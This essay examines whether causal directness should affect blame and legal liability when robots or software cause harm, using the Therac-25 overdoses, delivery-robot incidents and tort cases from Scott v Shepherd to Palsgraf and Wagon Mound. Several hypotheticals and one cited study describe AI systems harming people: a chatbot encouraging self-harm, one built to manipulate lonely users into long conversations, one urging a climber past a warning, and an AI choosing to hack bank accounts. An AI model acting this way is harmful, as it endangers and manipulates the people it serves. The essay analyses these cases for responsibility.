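# Causal directness and blame when robots or software cause harm

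## What the question is, and the terms it needs

A machine or program can injure someone directly or indirectly. An industrial arm can strike a worker, and a chatbot can give advice that harms the user who follows it. A harm is more causally direct when fewer separate events and choices come between an agent's act and the injury. Psychologists and legal scholars can study whether directness changes how people and courts assign responsibility. Whether it should is an ethical question, which may have a different answer.

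Suppose a hospital's dosing software misplaces a decimal point and calculates ten times the right dose of a drug. The error can reach the patient in four ways. A robot draws up the dose and injects it. A pump controlled by the software delivers it through a line already in the patient's arm. The software recommends the dose to a nurse, who gives it. Or the software recommends the dose to the patient at home, who takes it. The mistake, the drug and the injury are the same each time, but most readers will probably feel somewhat inclined to judge the cases differently.

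| Route | The machine's body | Contact or force | Choices between error and injury | Injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot injects | Moving arm | The robot pushes the needle in | None | Bodily |
| Pump delivers | Fixed device with a motor | Fluid through an existing line | None | Bodily |
| Nurse gives it | A screen | The nurse's hand | One, by a professional | Bodily |
| Patient takes it | A screen | The patient's own hand | One, by the victim | Bodily |

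The columns are four variables that people ordinarily lump together when they talk about "physical" and "digital" harm. Nobody gets the chance to stop the dose from either the robot or the pump, so someone who blames the robot's maker more than the pump's is reacting to the moving body or to the needle going in. Someone who blames those two makers equally, but blames the software's maker less once a nurse is involved, is reacting to the nurse's choice. Counting choices is also too crude, because the nurse and the patient each make one but are in different positions. The nurse has training and a duty to check, while the patient may have no way to check and is the person who gets hurt.

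Psychologists use "personal force" for force that comes from the agent's own muscles, as in a push by hand or with a pole, and their experiments on it concern people. A robot that strikes someone makes contact, but the force comes from its motor rather than from the muscles of anyone who might be held responsible for the injury.

The drug example keeps the kind of injury fixed, but real comparisons seldom do. A hand crushed by a robot and a bank account drained by software differ in whether the machine has a body, whether it touches the victim, how many choices are involved and what the injury is, so a difference in blame could come from any of the four. Harm from software can also be physical, as families allege in lawsuits against chatbot companies over deaths.

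On one view, a company bears more responsibility when its machine injures someone directly than when its product does so through another person's choice, since that person could have refused. On the rival view, directness does not matter in itself, and responsibility should depend on what each party could foresee and prevent and on how serious the injury is.

### A body does not make a harm direct

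An embodied robot is a machine that senses and moves in the physical world, such as an industrial arm, a delivery robot, a humanoid or an automated vehicle. Harm through software starts with a program's output and reaches the victim through a person's act, another system or a digital action. Robots can also cause harm indirectly, and software can cause it directly.

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating tumours with radiation. Its manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), installed eleven of them in the United States and Canada. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) used lawsuits and government records to reconstruct six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. The clearest case came on 11 April 1986 at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas. While entering the prescription for a man with skin cancer on his face,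 an operator noticed she had typed the code for X-rays. She changed it to the code for an electron beam, saw the message "beam ready" and turned the beam on.

The operator's final entries were correct, but the software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets and could miss a correction that a fast typist made in that time. X-ray treatment needs roughly a hundred times the beam current of electron treatment, and a filter weakens the beam. The patient got the high current without either the filter or the scanning that normally spreads an electron beam, and he died three weeks later. When AECL reproduced the fault, it measured 25,000 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) at the centre of the field; a typical single treatment is about 200.

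Few people would call the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, a robot. It stood in a shielded room and struck no one, and the fault was in its code, yet the injury followed within seconds. The operator pressed a key after the software had gone wrong, so the causal chain includes a human act. But she had decided to give the prescribed treatment, and no one chose the dose the patient received.

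Other Therac-25 cases are harder to classify. In Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the machine stopped and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed "P" for "proceed" four times, with the same result each time. The operator in Tyler did the same once in an earlier accident, in March 1986, when the screen showed 6 units delivered out of 202. The patient was already getting up from the table to find help, but the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. Leveson's later retelling, *Medical Devices*, explains that the beam was so intense that it saturated the dose sensors, which then registered a low dose. These operators chose to proceed, but on misleading information. It seems wrong to treat such a keystroke as equivalent to a nurse's decision to give a dose that she can see and check.

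An older model, the Therac-20, had the same software error, but its independent hardware circuits kept the beam from turning on when the error occurred. The error was only a nuisance there. At the University of Chicago, fuses blew whenever a new class of students began to practise on the machine. The machine's physical construction therefore greatly affected whether anyone got hurt, but had no bearing on whether any harm that did occur was direct.

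Delivery robots show the reverse pairing, in which a moving body causes harm indirectly. *Accessibility and The Crowded Sidewalk* (Bennett, Ackerman and colleagues, 2021) includes Emily Ackerman's account of crossing a street in Pittsburgh in a power wheelchair. A robot stood in the kerb ramp on the far side, about three inches from the edge, and stayed there as the walk signal ran out. She drove up the sloping side of the ramp, where her chair could easily have stuck, and took a painful jolt. The robot never touched her. The jolt came from her own manoeuvre, and the worse danger was that a driver would hit her. After she complained in public, strangers online told her that she had not been hit by a car. They are not a representative sample of the public, but they treated a harm without contact as hardly a harm.

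The same kind of machine can also hurt people by contact. Cortright (2026), in *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company*, reports a suit by a woman who alleges that a delivery robot repeatedly struck and injured her. A collision in West Hollywood in September 2025 falls between obstructing a person and striking one. According to Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025), the robot kept swerving into the path of a man's mobility scooter and then braked suddenly. The two made contact, but the scooter's own motion presumably supplied part of the force. Obstruction can be trivial. In ABC7's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026), several robots rerouted at once and bunched up on a pavement, crowding the route of a runner who witnessed it. A wheelchair user might have been unable to get past the same cluster.

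### Causes, liability and blame

The law starts with a broad test, which counts something as a "but-for" cause if the harm would not have happened without it. A 1995 California Supreme Court opinion, which the legal research service Alexi reproduces, gives the standard exception, where two causes coincide and either alone would have been enough. If two separate errors each produce a lethal dose, neither passes the test, so applying it would lead to the absurd conclusion that nothing killed the patient.

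Almost every accident has many but-for causes. In Tyler, they include the fault in the code and AECL's decision to rely on software where older machines had hardware safeguards. Another is that the hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April, four days before the second overdose. An AECL engineer had reportedly told the hospital that an overdose was impossible. Leveson and Turner think it is usually a serious mistake to look for a single cause.

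Courts therefore need a way to narrow down the causes. Proximate cause, or scope of liability, is the legal test of whether a but-for cause is closely enough connected to the harm to carry liability. Directness could play a part in this test, but courts usually rely on foreseeability, which is roughly whether a reasonable party in the defendant's position would have expected harm of that kind. This can differ from what the defendant actually expected, so a company does not escape liability by failing to look for risks. AECL's 1983 safety analysis, for example, left out residual software errors and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, without justifying the figure.

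An intervening act is a later act, by the victim or a third party, that comes between the defendant's conduct and the harm. The nurse's injection and the patient's swallowing of the pills are examples. If a court treats the act as ending the defendant's liability, it is called a superseding cause. According to Quimbee, a study aid for law students, the defendant remains liable if the act was foreseeable but not otherwise. A criminal-law textbook chapter, *Proximate Cause (or "Legal Cause")*, treats that formula as a little too simple and separates acts that respond to the defendant's conduct from acts that merely coincide with it. A nurse who follows the software's recommendation is responding to it, while a visitor who happens to tamper with the drip is a coincidence, and the tampering is much more likely to count as a superseding cause.

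Most claims of this sort allege negligence, which requires proof that the defendant was careless. Strict liability is liability for harm without that proof, but it still requires causation, so a maker can argue that the nurse's act, not its product, was the legal cause.

Blame is a judgement about how much criticism an agent deserves for an outcome, while wrongness is a judgement about the act. Giving a tenfold overdose is wrong, but a nurse whose screen showed a normal dose deserves little blame for it. A company that ships untested dosing software acts wrongly even if, by luck, there is no injury to blame it for. Researchers do not always follow this usage. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) use "blame" interchangeably with legal fault, so their figures do not measure moral criticism specifically.

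### Who can bear responsibility

The candidates for blame are the machine, its maker, its deployer, its operator, its user and the victim. Under American law, the machine cannot be a defendant, bear fault or pay compensation, because an AI system is not a legal person. Still, about a third of the participants whom Nguyen and colleagues asked to act as jurors gave the AI system some of the fault when the form allowed it.

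The maker is usually a company, and the individuals inside it can be hard to reach. One programmer wrote the Therac-25's software over several years and left AECL in 1986. Lawyers in one suit could not get basic facts about that person's training from the company. The deployer is whoever puts the system into use, who may also be its maker. The Therac-25's deployers were hospitals. The first patient known to have been hurt, a woman in Marietta, Georgia, reportedly sued the hospital, the manufacturer and a service organisation.

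An operator runs or supervises the machine. The technician in Tyler was an operator, and she testified that her instructors had told her about "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose seemed virtually impossible. A user asks a system for an output and acts on it. In the drug example, the nurse is a user, and so is the patient at home, who is also the victim. If a jury finds the patient partly at fault for relying on the software, the patient receives less compensation, and how much less depends on the jurisdiction. A victim who loses $100,000 and bears one per cent of the fault recovers $99,000 under comparative negligence and nothing under the older rule of contributory negligence.

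### What vignette experiments measure

Much of the evidence on blame comes from vignette experiments. Researchers write versions of a short story about a harm, changing one feature between them, then show each version to a different group and ask for ratings. If the ratings differ by more than chance would explain, the feature caused the difference.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave online participants a story in which an AI system hacked bank accounts for a user. When the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, participants put the AI's blame at about 74 out of 100 and the user's at 50. When the user ordered the hacking, participants put the AI's blame at 47 and the user's at 87. In both versions the AI carried out the theft and was closest to it in the causal chain. Changing who chose the means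 was enough to reverse the order of blame, an effect that real cases could not show as clearly.

That control makes vignettes less like real decisions, so the judgements participants state may differ from a jury's verdict. The story states who did what, which a trial spends most of its time trying to establish. Participants read a paragraph and answer alone for a small fee, knowing that nobody will pay damages because of their answer, whereas jurors hear rival accounts, receive instructions on the law and must agree with one another. Nguyen and colleagues made their study somewhat more like a trial by training their 199 participants in tests for lack of care, but-for causation and foreseeability before asking them to divide fault by percentage, but participants still judged written scenarios individually and online.

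They are still relevant to law. Carro and Lagnado cite a long-standing argument, which they trace to the legal theorists Hart and Honoré, that courts often decide causation by common sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* includes among its basic questions how far legal causation matches the everyday kind. Verdicts also miss information that experiments can capture. A verdict form has no line for the AI system, so it cannot record blame that jurors would have placed on the system. Many disputes never produce a verdict. For example, the woman in Marietta, who lost a breast and the use of her arm, settled her case out of court.

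## The case that direct physical harm carries more responsibility

Eighteenth-century English law had two ways to sue over a log thrown into the road. A man hit by the log as it landed could sue in trespass, the action for direct and forcible injury, while a man who tripped over it afterwards had to sue in trespass on the case, which covered consequential injury. The thrower might have to pay either way, so the split doesn't show that judges thought the second injury less blameworthy. But a victim who picked the wrong action lost, so judges had to explain what made an injury direct, and in *Scott v Shepherd* (1773) they could not agree.

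Shepherd threw a lit squib, a small firework, into a crowded market house in Somerset. It landed on Yates's gingerbread stall. A bystander, Willis, grabbed it and threw it across the market to protect himself and Yates. It landed among the goods of another trader, Ryal, who threw it again. It hit Scott in the face as it exploded, and he lost an eye. Scott sued Shepherd in trespass, so he could win only if the judges treated Shepherd's throw as a direct cause of the injury, even though two other people had thrown the squib after him.

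Three of the four judges found for Scott. Chief Justice De Grey treated everything after the first throw as a continuation of it. He did not count Willis and Ryal as free agents, because they were "acting under a compulsive necessity for their own safety and self-preservation". Justice Nares relied on the unlawfulness of the first throw and compared Shepherd to someone who turns a mad ox loose in a crowd. Justice Blackstone dissented because he thought the squib had come to rest on Yates's stall and two people had then used their own judgement in throwing it again. He argued that if a man tosses a football into the street and a hundred people kick it about before it breaks a shop window, the shopkeeper's trespass claim is against the last kicker. He still thought Shepherd would probably have been liable in an action on the case.

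De Grey and Blackstone voted differently, but both cared whether Willis and Ryal had acted freely, and neither simply counted throws. Counting throws would make Ryal more responsible than Shepherd, which seems wrong. The most defensible version of the view that directness matters therefore follows De Grey in treating an injury as direct unless someone else's free choice comes between the first act and the injury. A robot arm's software may perform thousands of operations before the arm strikes a worker, but the injury is still direct in this sense because no one had a chance to refuse during that sequence.

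### Directness as a test of liability

Under the Court of Appeal's ruling *In re Polemis & Furness, Withy & Co* (1921), directness determined how far liability extended. Stevedores were moving cases of benzine out of a ship's hold when their sling or its rope caught a wooden board. The board fell into the hold and struck a spark that lit petrol vapour, and the ship burned. Arbitrators found that the stevedores could have expected a falling board to do some damage, but not to cause a spark. The charterers, who were liable for the stevedores' carelessness, still had to pay for the whole ship, almost £200,000. Lord Justice Bankes held that once a careless act had directly caused the damage, it did not matter what the careless party had anticipated. Lord Justice Scrutton asked whether the damage was "directly traceable to the negligent act", and excluded damage from independent causes unconnected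 with that act.

The Privy Council replaced the *Polemis* test with foreseeability in 1961, in *Wagon Mound* (reproduced on BAILII), but *Polemis* is still the clearest example of a court treating directness as important in itself. Under that test, if a negligently operated warehouse robot knocked over a shelf and the shelf set off an explosion that no one could have expected, the operator would have had to pay for the explosion too. The test alone would not protect a chatbot company when a user follows the chatbot's advice, because that user is hardly an independent cause unconnected to the chatbot. The company would need some further reason why the user's choice should relieve it of liability.

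### When a later choice takes over

H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave that reason in *Causation in the Law*. According to the abstract of *Causation Outside the Law*, their common-sense view of legal causation rests on the everyday distinction between causes and "mere conditions". Someone who leaves a ladder in the garden makes a burglary possible, but most people would say the burglar caused the loss. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), a critical study of causation in criminal law, quotes the principle Hart and Honoré drew from such cases. A second person's "free, deliberate, and informed intervention" normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility, provided the second person intends to exploit the situation and the two are not acting together.

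Glanville Williams, a scholar of criminal law, gave the principle a moral basis, which he called the autonomy doctrine. Under this doctrine, the last person to make a free and informed choice is responsible, together with any accomplices. Williams accepted that people's choices have causes that scientists can study. But he argued that, when assigning responsibility, others should treat an adult's decision as his own if he understands what he is doing and no one has put him under pressure.

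The House of Lords applied this to drug suppliers in 2007. It held that a supplier is "never" guilty of manslaughter when the buyer freely takes the drug and dies of it, if the buyer was "a fully-informed and responsible adult" (*R v Kennedy (No 2)*, 2007, Inner Temple Library).

For software, this argument rests on respect for the person who decides whether to act on its output. Suppose an adult asks a chatbot for a climbing route, reads an accurate warning that the rock is loose, and goes anyway. Holding the company responsible for his fall would treat his decision as if the company had made it. It would also give the company a reason to withhold the route from everyone else, including climbers who would have used it sensibly.

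The word "informed" limits the argument considerably. In the dosing example, the patient at home knows that he is swallowing pills, but not that the dose is ten times too high. The nurse doesn't know either. Neither has made an informed choice about the thing that does the damage, so Hart and Honoré's principle gives the software's maker no relief in either case. (The nurse may separately be at fault for failing to check.)

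English judges have read the requirement quite broadly. *Novus Actus and Beyond* discusses Field, who stood to inherit from another man and encouraged him to drink large amounts of whisky, intending it to kill him. The victim knew what whisky was and how strong it was. The trial judge nevertheless told the jury that they could treat giving him the drink as a cause of death unless he knew it was meant to kill him, and the appeal judges upheld the conviction. The article finds this surprising, since Field's intention did not change what the victim was drinking. If the ruling is right, a user who understands the physical risk can still be uninformed because he misunderstands the other party's purposes. The same reasoning might apply to a chatbot that flatters a user into taking a risk, though a court would first have to find a person or company with the relevant purpose.

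### Bodily integrity and being used

The principle of intervening choice does not explain why bodily injury should be especially serious. One explanation is that a person's body is his own. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Warren Quinn considers a morality that permits anyone to injure a person whenever others would gain more than that person would lose. Under that morality, a person has no real say over his body, which in effect belongs to the community. Quinn concludes that rights against harm must be stronger than rights to help. Frances Howard-Snyder objected that Quinn had not shown why those rights, rather than some other set, should come first.

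*If This Is My Body* (Woollard, 2013) argues from pairs of cases. In one pair, a snake has bitten Bob, who will die unless he reaches hospital. In the first case, a boulder is rolling towards Victor, who is trapped, and Bob could stop it only by parking his car in its path and missing his treatment. In the second, the boulder blocks Bob's road, and he pushes it down a slope, where it kills Victor. Most people think that Bob may drive on in the first case but may not push the boulder in the second. Woollard argues that the push is part of the sequence of events that kills Victor, while Bob's failure to park is only a background condition. On this view, a rule against pushing protects Victor from "harmful imposition", meaning that other people's actions or needs intrude on what is his. Woollard argues that nothing really belongs to anyone without such protection.

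This considerably strengthens the case that direct harm carries more responsibility. A robot arm that crushes a hand intrudes on something that belongs to the worker, whereas accurate advice leaves the user in charge of his own body. Woollard also remarks that people do not usually describe an agent as doing harm when the harm came about entirely through someone else's independent choice.

But the argument applies even without touch, since the boulder kills Victor without Bob ever going near him. Woollard also applies it to cars and other belongings, so software that empties a bank account intrudes on what belongs to the victim too. Ranking the hand above the account requires a further reason, perhaps that lost money can be replaced, unlike a hand. That seems right, but it concerns the kind of injury and applies equally when the injury is indirect.

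The doctrine of double effect holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. The standard example compares a bomber who kills civilians to break the enemy's morale with one who bombs a military target, knowing that as many civilians will die. In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Quinn (1989) revised the doctrine to require a stronger justification for harmful "direct agency" than for equally harmful indirect agency. On the definition quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, harmful direct agency occurs when someone deliberately involves people in something to further his own purpose through their involvement, and harm comes to them at least partly from that. The phrase is easy to misread, because "direct" here depends on the agent's purpose rather than on how directly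 he physically causes the harm.

Quinn said the extra wrong lies in presuming that the victim is "available for one's purposes". *A Problem for the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Reibetanz, 1998) presents this as a more precise account of what is wrong with using people, since an objection to using people as such would implausibly condemn using them in ways that benefit them.

Quinn's account does not require a short causal chain. He explicitly denied that the harm must be causally close to whatever the agent finds useful. If a delivery robot accidentally runs into a pedestrian, the collision is not direct agency, despite the contact, because the company had no use for the pedestrian. Suppose instead that a company designs a chatbot to keep lonely people talking because long conversations earn it more money. If the conversations damage those users, the company's agency is direct in Quinn's sense,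 even though no machine touched them, because it deliberately involved them for its own ends. His account therefore supports heavier responsibility when an armed drone hits its target, and may also support it for some software companies, but it does not support it for ordinary robot accidents.

### What the law protects, and why robots might be different

Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, already protects people more strongly against physical injury than against financial loss. Under the economic loss rule, someone who has lost only money generally cannot recover it in tort and must rely on a contract, if there is one. *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (Calo, 2015) describes how American courts used the rule to limit liability for faulty software. In 1994, for example, a federal appeals court relied on the rule to bar a claim against IBM over lost data. When a software error physically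 injured someone, courts let the tort claim proceed. Courts also restrict claims for purely emotional harm, often by asking whether the claimant was in physical danger or saw a close relative get hurt. A common justification is that financial loss and distress can spread from one accident to an indefinite number of people.

These rules sort cases by the type of injury. A warehouse robot that stops working and costs its owner a day's sales has caused only economic loss, while a dosing program that kills a patient has caused physical harm, no matter who gave the drug.

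Calo, a law professor, expects robots to unsettle the legal protections that software companies have enjoyed, since Congress would find it hard to give robot makers a similar immunity. Information on the internet copies and spreads easily, and courts and Congress could shield the companies that handle it because, for the most part, only information was at stake. Robots also run on software, whose behaviour is hard to predict, but they can break bones. Calo calls this quality embodiment. The free-speech arguments for shielding websites don't apply to machines that physically injure people.

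Calo distinguishes between informing and acting. A system acts to the extent that it changes its environment directly, and merely presenting information that someone can understand does not count. When a driver drifts out of lane, some cars give a warning and others push back through the steering wheel. Calo counts only the push as acting, even though both responses may use the same sensors and much the same code. He acknowledges that the distinction is not sharp. One of his colleagues dropped and broke his phone because he saw a spider run across it. The spider was only an image in an exterminator's advertisement, but it affected him much as a shove would have. Calo thinks such cases may force courts to reconsider the difference between display and force.

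Balkin (2015), in *The Path of Robotics Law*, replies that physical injury isn't an essential feature of robotics. It stands out to lawyers because judges had already limited software makers' liability for economic loss, but not for bodily harm. This seems to me a fair limit on what the argument can prove.

If Balkin is right, embodiment shows where existing law will come under strain, but it can't also be an independent reason for the law to favour bodies.

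### What the view predicts for robots and chatbots

Together, these arguments imply that a company should bear most of the responsibility when its robot injures someone who had no chance to refuse. With a chatbot, the company's share should fall as the user's choice becomes freer and better informed. The company should bear almost no responsibility in the case of the climber who read the warning, but nearly as much as the robot maker in the case of the patient who could not have known the dose was wrong. Its share should also stay high when the user is a child or an adult in acute distress.

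On this version, neither De Grey nor Hart and Honoré gives a reason to hold the injecting robot's maker more responsible than the pump's maker.

### Whether "direct" has a settled meaning

One objection is that these writers measure different things. De Grey looked for compulsion, Scrutton for independent causes, Quinn for deliberate use and Calo for a change in the physical environment. Even the principle of free choice gives uneven results. *Novus Actus and Beyond* points out that in one English case an attacker remained responsible although the victim had refused a blood transfusion for religious reasons and after careful thought, whereas in *Kennedy* the buyer's decision to take the drug relieved the supplier of responsibility. Yet an addict who craves his next fix is a standard philosophical example of someone who is not free. Judges have also held a gunman responsible when a police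 officer chose to fire back and killed the person the gunman was using as a shield.

The best reply is that most of these cases fit De Grey's reasoning. The attacker and the gunman forced other people to respond somehow, as Shepherd did with the squib. Kennedy put no pressure on the buyer, a difference that *Novus Actus and Beyond* itself suggests. Some evidence also indicates that the underlying distinctions are not arbitrary. In *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Summers draws on experimental psychology and finds that Hart and Honoré's two main principles, choice and abnormality, are empirically well-founded.

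This reply answers the charge that directness is meaningless, but it doesn't establish that the ordinary distinction is fair, since people can share a bias. It also doesn't explain the case of the addict, which matters for chatbots because a dependent user may not be very free even when no one is pressuring them.

### The designer who never touches the victim

A robot's designer may live in another country and may have finished the work years before the accident. If directness means closeness to the victim, the designer seems no more responsible than a chatbot's programmer.

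Nares argued in 1773 that a defendant need not touch the plaintiff to be liable if he acts through some means. Even Blackstone agreed that a wild beast turned loose is only an instrument of the person who releases it. Quinn's account of doing harm also covers harm done through objects. He imagines a train passenger on his way to save some drowning people who sees someone tied to the track ahead. The passenger could stop the train, but he lets it run on because he wants to arrive. Quinn thinks that the passenger kills the person on the track, because the train is acting as his agent. By the same reasoning, a company that keeps a dangerous robot running because it wants the work done is responsible for what the robot does, however far away its managers are.

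The answer is convincing, but it applies equally to software. A program that drains an account or sets a pump is as much its company's instrument as a robot arm is. The cases differ in whether anyone made a free and informed choice along the way, and people make such choices around robots too. Suppose a factory manager switches off a robot's safety sensor to speed up production, knowing that the arm could then hit someone. The worker it crushes had no choice, but the manager made a free and informed one. If an informed user's choice protects a chatbot company from blame, the robot's maker could use the same reasoning to blame the manager.

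## The case that the route of a harm should not matter

A robot maker that knows managers sometimes switch off safety sensors can build an arm that will not run with its sensor off. If the maker does nothing, and a manager switches off the sensor and the arm crushes a worker, the manager's choice is a poor excuse for the maker, which should have guarded against it. On this view, responsibility depends on what each party could foresee and control, not in itself on how many people acted between the design and the injury.

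Another argument for ignoring the route is that a company that profits from a product should pay for the injuries the product causes, even if the company was not at fault. If a company took every reasonable precaution and its robot still hurt someone, the company would owe nothing on grounds of foreseeability, but under this argument it may have to pay because it made money from the robot.

### From directness to foreseeability

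Helen Palsgraf was standing on a railway platform in New York when two guards, one pulling and the other pushing, helped a man board a moving train. His parcel, wrapped in newspaper, fell onto the rails. The fireworks inside exploded, and the shock knocked over some scales at the far end of the platform, which hit Palsgraf. In *Palsgraf v Long Is. R.R. Co*, Chief Judge Cardozo (1928) held for a four-to-three majority that the railroad did not have to pay her.

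The railroad conceded in its brief that the explosion was "the direct cause of the plaintiff's injuries". Cardozo thought causation was irrelevant because the guards had not been careless towards Palsgraf. Nothing about the parcel suggested that dropping it could hurt someone so far away. He wrote that "the risk reasonably to be perceived defines the duty to be obeyed". He associated the older requirement of direct, personal aggression with trespass, the action Scott had brought over the squib, and said that liability for other kinds of damage developed later. He did not require a defendant to foresee the exact way an accident would happen, as long as the possibility of an accident was clear. This matters for robots and software because no designer can list every way they might fail.

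Judge Andrews dissented. He thought that everyone owes a duty of care to the world at large, and that judges limit liability afterwards by refusing to trace consequences beyond a certain point. He wrote, "This is not logic. It is practical politics." He gave some weight to a direct connection "without too many intervening causes", but only as one of several rough guides to where to stop, along with foresight and distance in time and space.

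In *Palsgraf*, Cardozo was willing to assume, without deciding, that someone who had been careless towards the plaintiff might be liable for every consequence, however extraordinary, and he cited *Polemis* in support. The Privy Council addressed that possibility in *The Wagon Mound*. According to CaseBriefsCo's *Overseas Tankship (U.K.) Ltd. v. Morts Dock Eng. Co., Ltd*, the ship *Wagon Mound* discharged a large quantity of furnace oil while moored about 600 feet from a wharf in Sydney. The oil spread to the wharf, where workers were welding another ship's masts, and later caught fire. The trial judge found that the ship's charterers could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water. They could have expected it to foul the slipways, which it did, though only slightly. Under *Polemis*, that slight damage made them liable for the fire as well, and the Australian court reluctantly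 ruled against them.

Viscount Simonds (1961), in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd*, reversed that ruling and rejected *Polemis*. In one of his arguments, a careless oil spill causes an unforeseeable fire that burns the property of two neighbours, and the oil also foreseeably fouls one neighbour's slipway. Under *Polemis*, that neighbour recovers for the fire damage and the other recovers nothing, although both suffered the same loss in the fire. Simonds thought such a system would be hard to defend.

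He also discussed an attempt to preserve *Polemis* by limiting it to the "immediate physical consequences" of a careless act. He found it hard to see why the law should treat those differently from other consequences, or where the line would fall. Anyone who wants a special rule for robots faces the same two questions.

Foreseeability can also extend liability. Simonds wrote that it would be equally wrong for someone to escape liability, "however 'indirect' the damage", if he could reasonably have foreseen the intervening events. Under a foreseeability test, the operator of the warehouse robot that knocked over a shelf would not pay for an explosion no one could have expected, but a chatbot company could not escape liability merely because the user acted last.

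### The risk standard

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* is a summary of American law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, and courts may adopt its rules or ignore them. As Steenson (2023) explains, the Institute moved foreseeability from the question of duty, where Cardozo had put it, to the question of whether the defendant was careless. It also replaced the term "proximate cause" with "scope of liability". Justice Hecht (2009), in *Thompson v. Kaczinski*, adopted the new approach for Iowa and repeated the drafters' reason for changing the name, which was that jurors tended to misread "proximate cause" as meaning a single cause, the one nearest to the harm in time or place.

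Under the drafters' "risk standard", a careless person is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless. In their example, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it on her foot and breaks a toe. The hunter was careless, and the toe would not have broken if he had kept the gun. But he was careless because she might shoot someone, so he is not liable for the toe, even though the injury was physical and very little happened between his act and the harm.

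The facts of *Thompson v. Kaczinski* are almost the reverse. A couple took a trampoline apart and left the pieces unsecured about 38 feet from a gravel road. A few weeks later a storm blew the top onto the road, and a driver swerved to avoid it and rolled his car. The wind and the driver's steering came between the couple's conduct and his injuries. The Iowa Supreme Court still sent the case to trial, because a jury could find that such a crash was one of the risks of leaving the trampoline loose.

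The drafters applied the same rule to intervening acts. Section 34, which Goldberg and Zipursky (2009) quote, covers harms that a force of nature or an independent act also helped to cause, and it limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. So someone else's free choice does not excuse the defendant if it was one of those risks. Otherwise some duties would be pointless. Because every theft is a thief's own decision, a security firm that left a warehouse unlocked could never be liable for a theft.

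The House of Lords reasoned similarly in *Reeves v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (1999). Police officers knew that a prisoner might try to kill himself but neglected a precaution, and he took his own life. The judges accepted that he was of sound mind but still held the police liable, because the officers had a duty to prevent that very act. They halved the damages to reflect his share of responsibility. The ruling is hard to reconcile with the principle that a free and informed choice relieves everyone who acted earlier of responsibility. But a duty to protect a sane adult from himself is unusual, and the police owed it because they had him in custody. A chatbot company could argue that it has no such relationship with its users.

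Goldberg and Zipursky think the *Restatement* goes too far in making people liable for enabling someone else's wrong. A further problem is how to describe the risk. *Hill ex rel. Hill v. Damm* (Judge Doyle, 2011) involved a suit against a school bus company that let a thirteen-year-old girl off near the business of a man whom police were investigating for sexually abusing her. The man then had her murdered. Another of the company's drivers had predicted over the radio that the man would kill her. The trial judge ruled that the company had to guard against further sexual abuse but not murder. The appeals court held that a jury should have decided, since jurors could reasonably describe the risk as physical harm from contact with the man.

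The drafters give no rule for choosing between such descriptions, and Doyle found their provisions "as clear as mud". Jurors who feel that indirect harm is less serious could therefore describe the risk narrowly whenever the harm was indirect, and directness would affect the verdict without anyone mentioning it.

### A faulty sensor and a chatbot that encourages self-harm

Suppose a company's tests show that the sensor on its warehouse robot sometimes misses people who are crouching, and the company sells the robot anyway. To decide whether that was careless, a court would consider how likely an injury was, how bad it could be and how burdensome it would have been to prevent. The company was careless because the robot might run into someone and a second sensor was cheap.

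The court then compares the actual injury with that risk. If the robot crushes a crouching worker, the two match. They probably also match if a worker jumps out of the robot's way and falls off a loading dock, even though the robot never touches him. They do not match if a technician replacing the bad sensor drops it on his foot. He was holding the sensor only because it had failed, and a piece of the robot did hit him, but his injury is like the child's broken toe.

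Suppose a company's tests show that in long conversations its chatbot tends to agree with users who say they would be better off dead, and sometimes encourages them to hurt themselves. The company could train the chatbot to direct these users to help instead, but it releases the product unchanged. This is careless because a vulnerable user might act on the encouragement. If a user does, his injury is the kind that made the release careless, and his own act cannot excuse the company because that act was the risk it took. If he instead walks in front of a car because he is absorbed in an ordinary conversation with the chatbot, the company's carelessness about self-harm is irrelevant to his injury.

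But-for causation is harder to prove in the chatbot case. It is usually obvious that the worker would have been unhurt if the robot had stopped, but the chatbot's user may have been suicidal already, and his family has to show that he would otherwise have lived. That difficulty is no reason to discount the harm once they have proved causation.

In *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008), the House of Lords held an employer liable for the suicide of a worker injured by a machine. Law Gazette reports that an automated robot arm on a car production line hit Mr Corr on the head, severing his right ear and nearly decapitating him (other accounts say that a metal panel hit him). He became severely depressed and killed himself six years later. According to a summary by the law firm Thompsons, depression was a foreseeable result of the accident, and his widow did not also have to show that suicide was foreseeable.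 But Curran (2008), in *Suicide and employer liability*, notes that the judges did not think he had made a voluntary, informed decision. Hart and Honoré could therefore accept the result too.

The two views also agree about the climber who ignored an accurate warning about loose rock, since a company that warned him properly was not careless. They differ if the chatbot gives the same warning but then spends an hour urging him to ignore it. He still knows about the rock, so his choice may be informed. But the company could have foreseen that some users would give in, so under the risk standard it could be liable, perhaps for a reduced share. That seems the better answer, because the warning did not make the urging less dangerous.

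### Making the seller bear the loss

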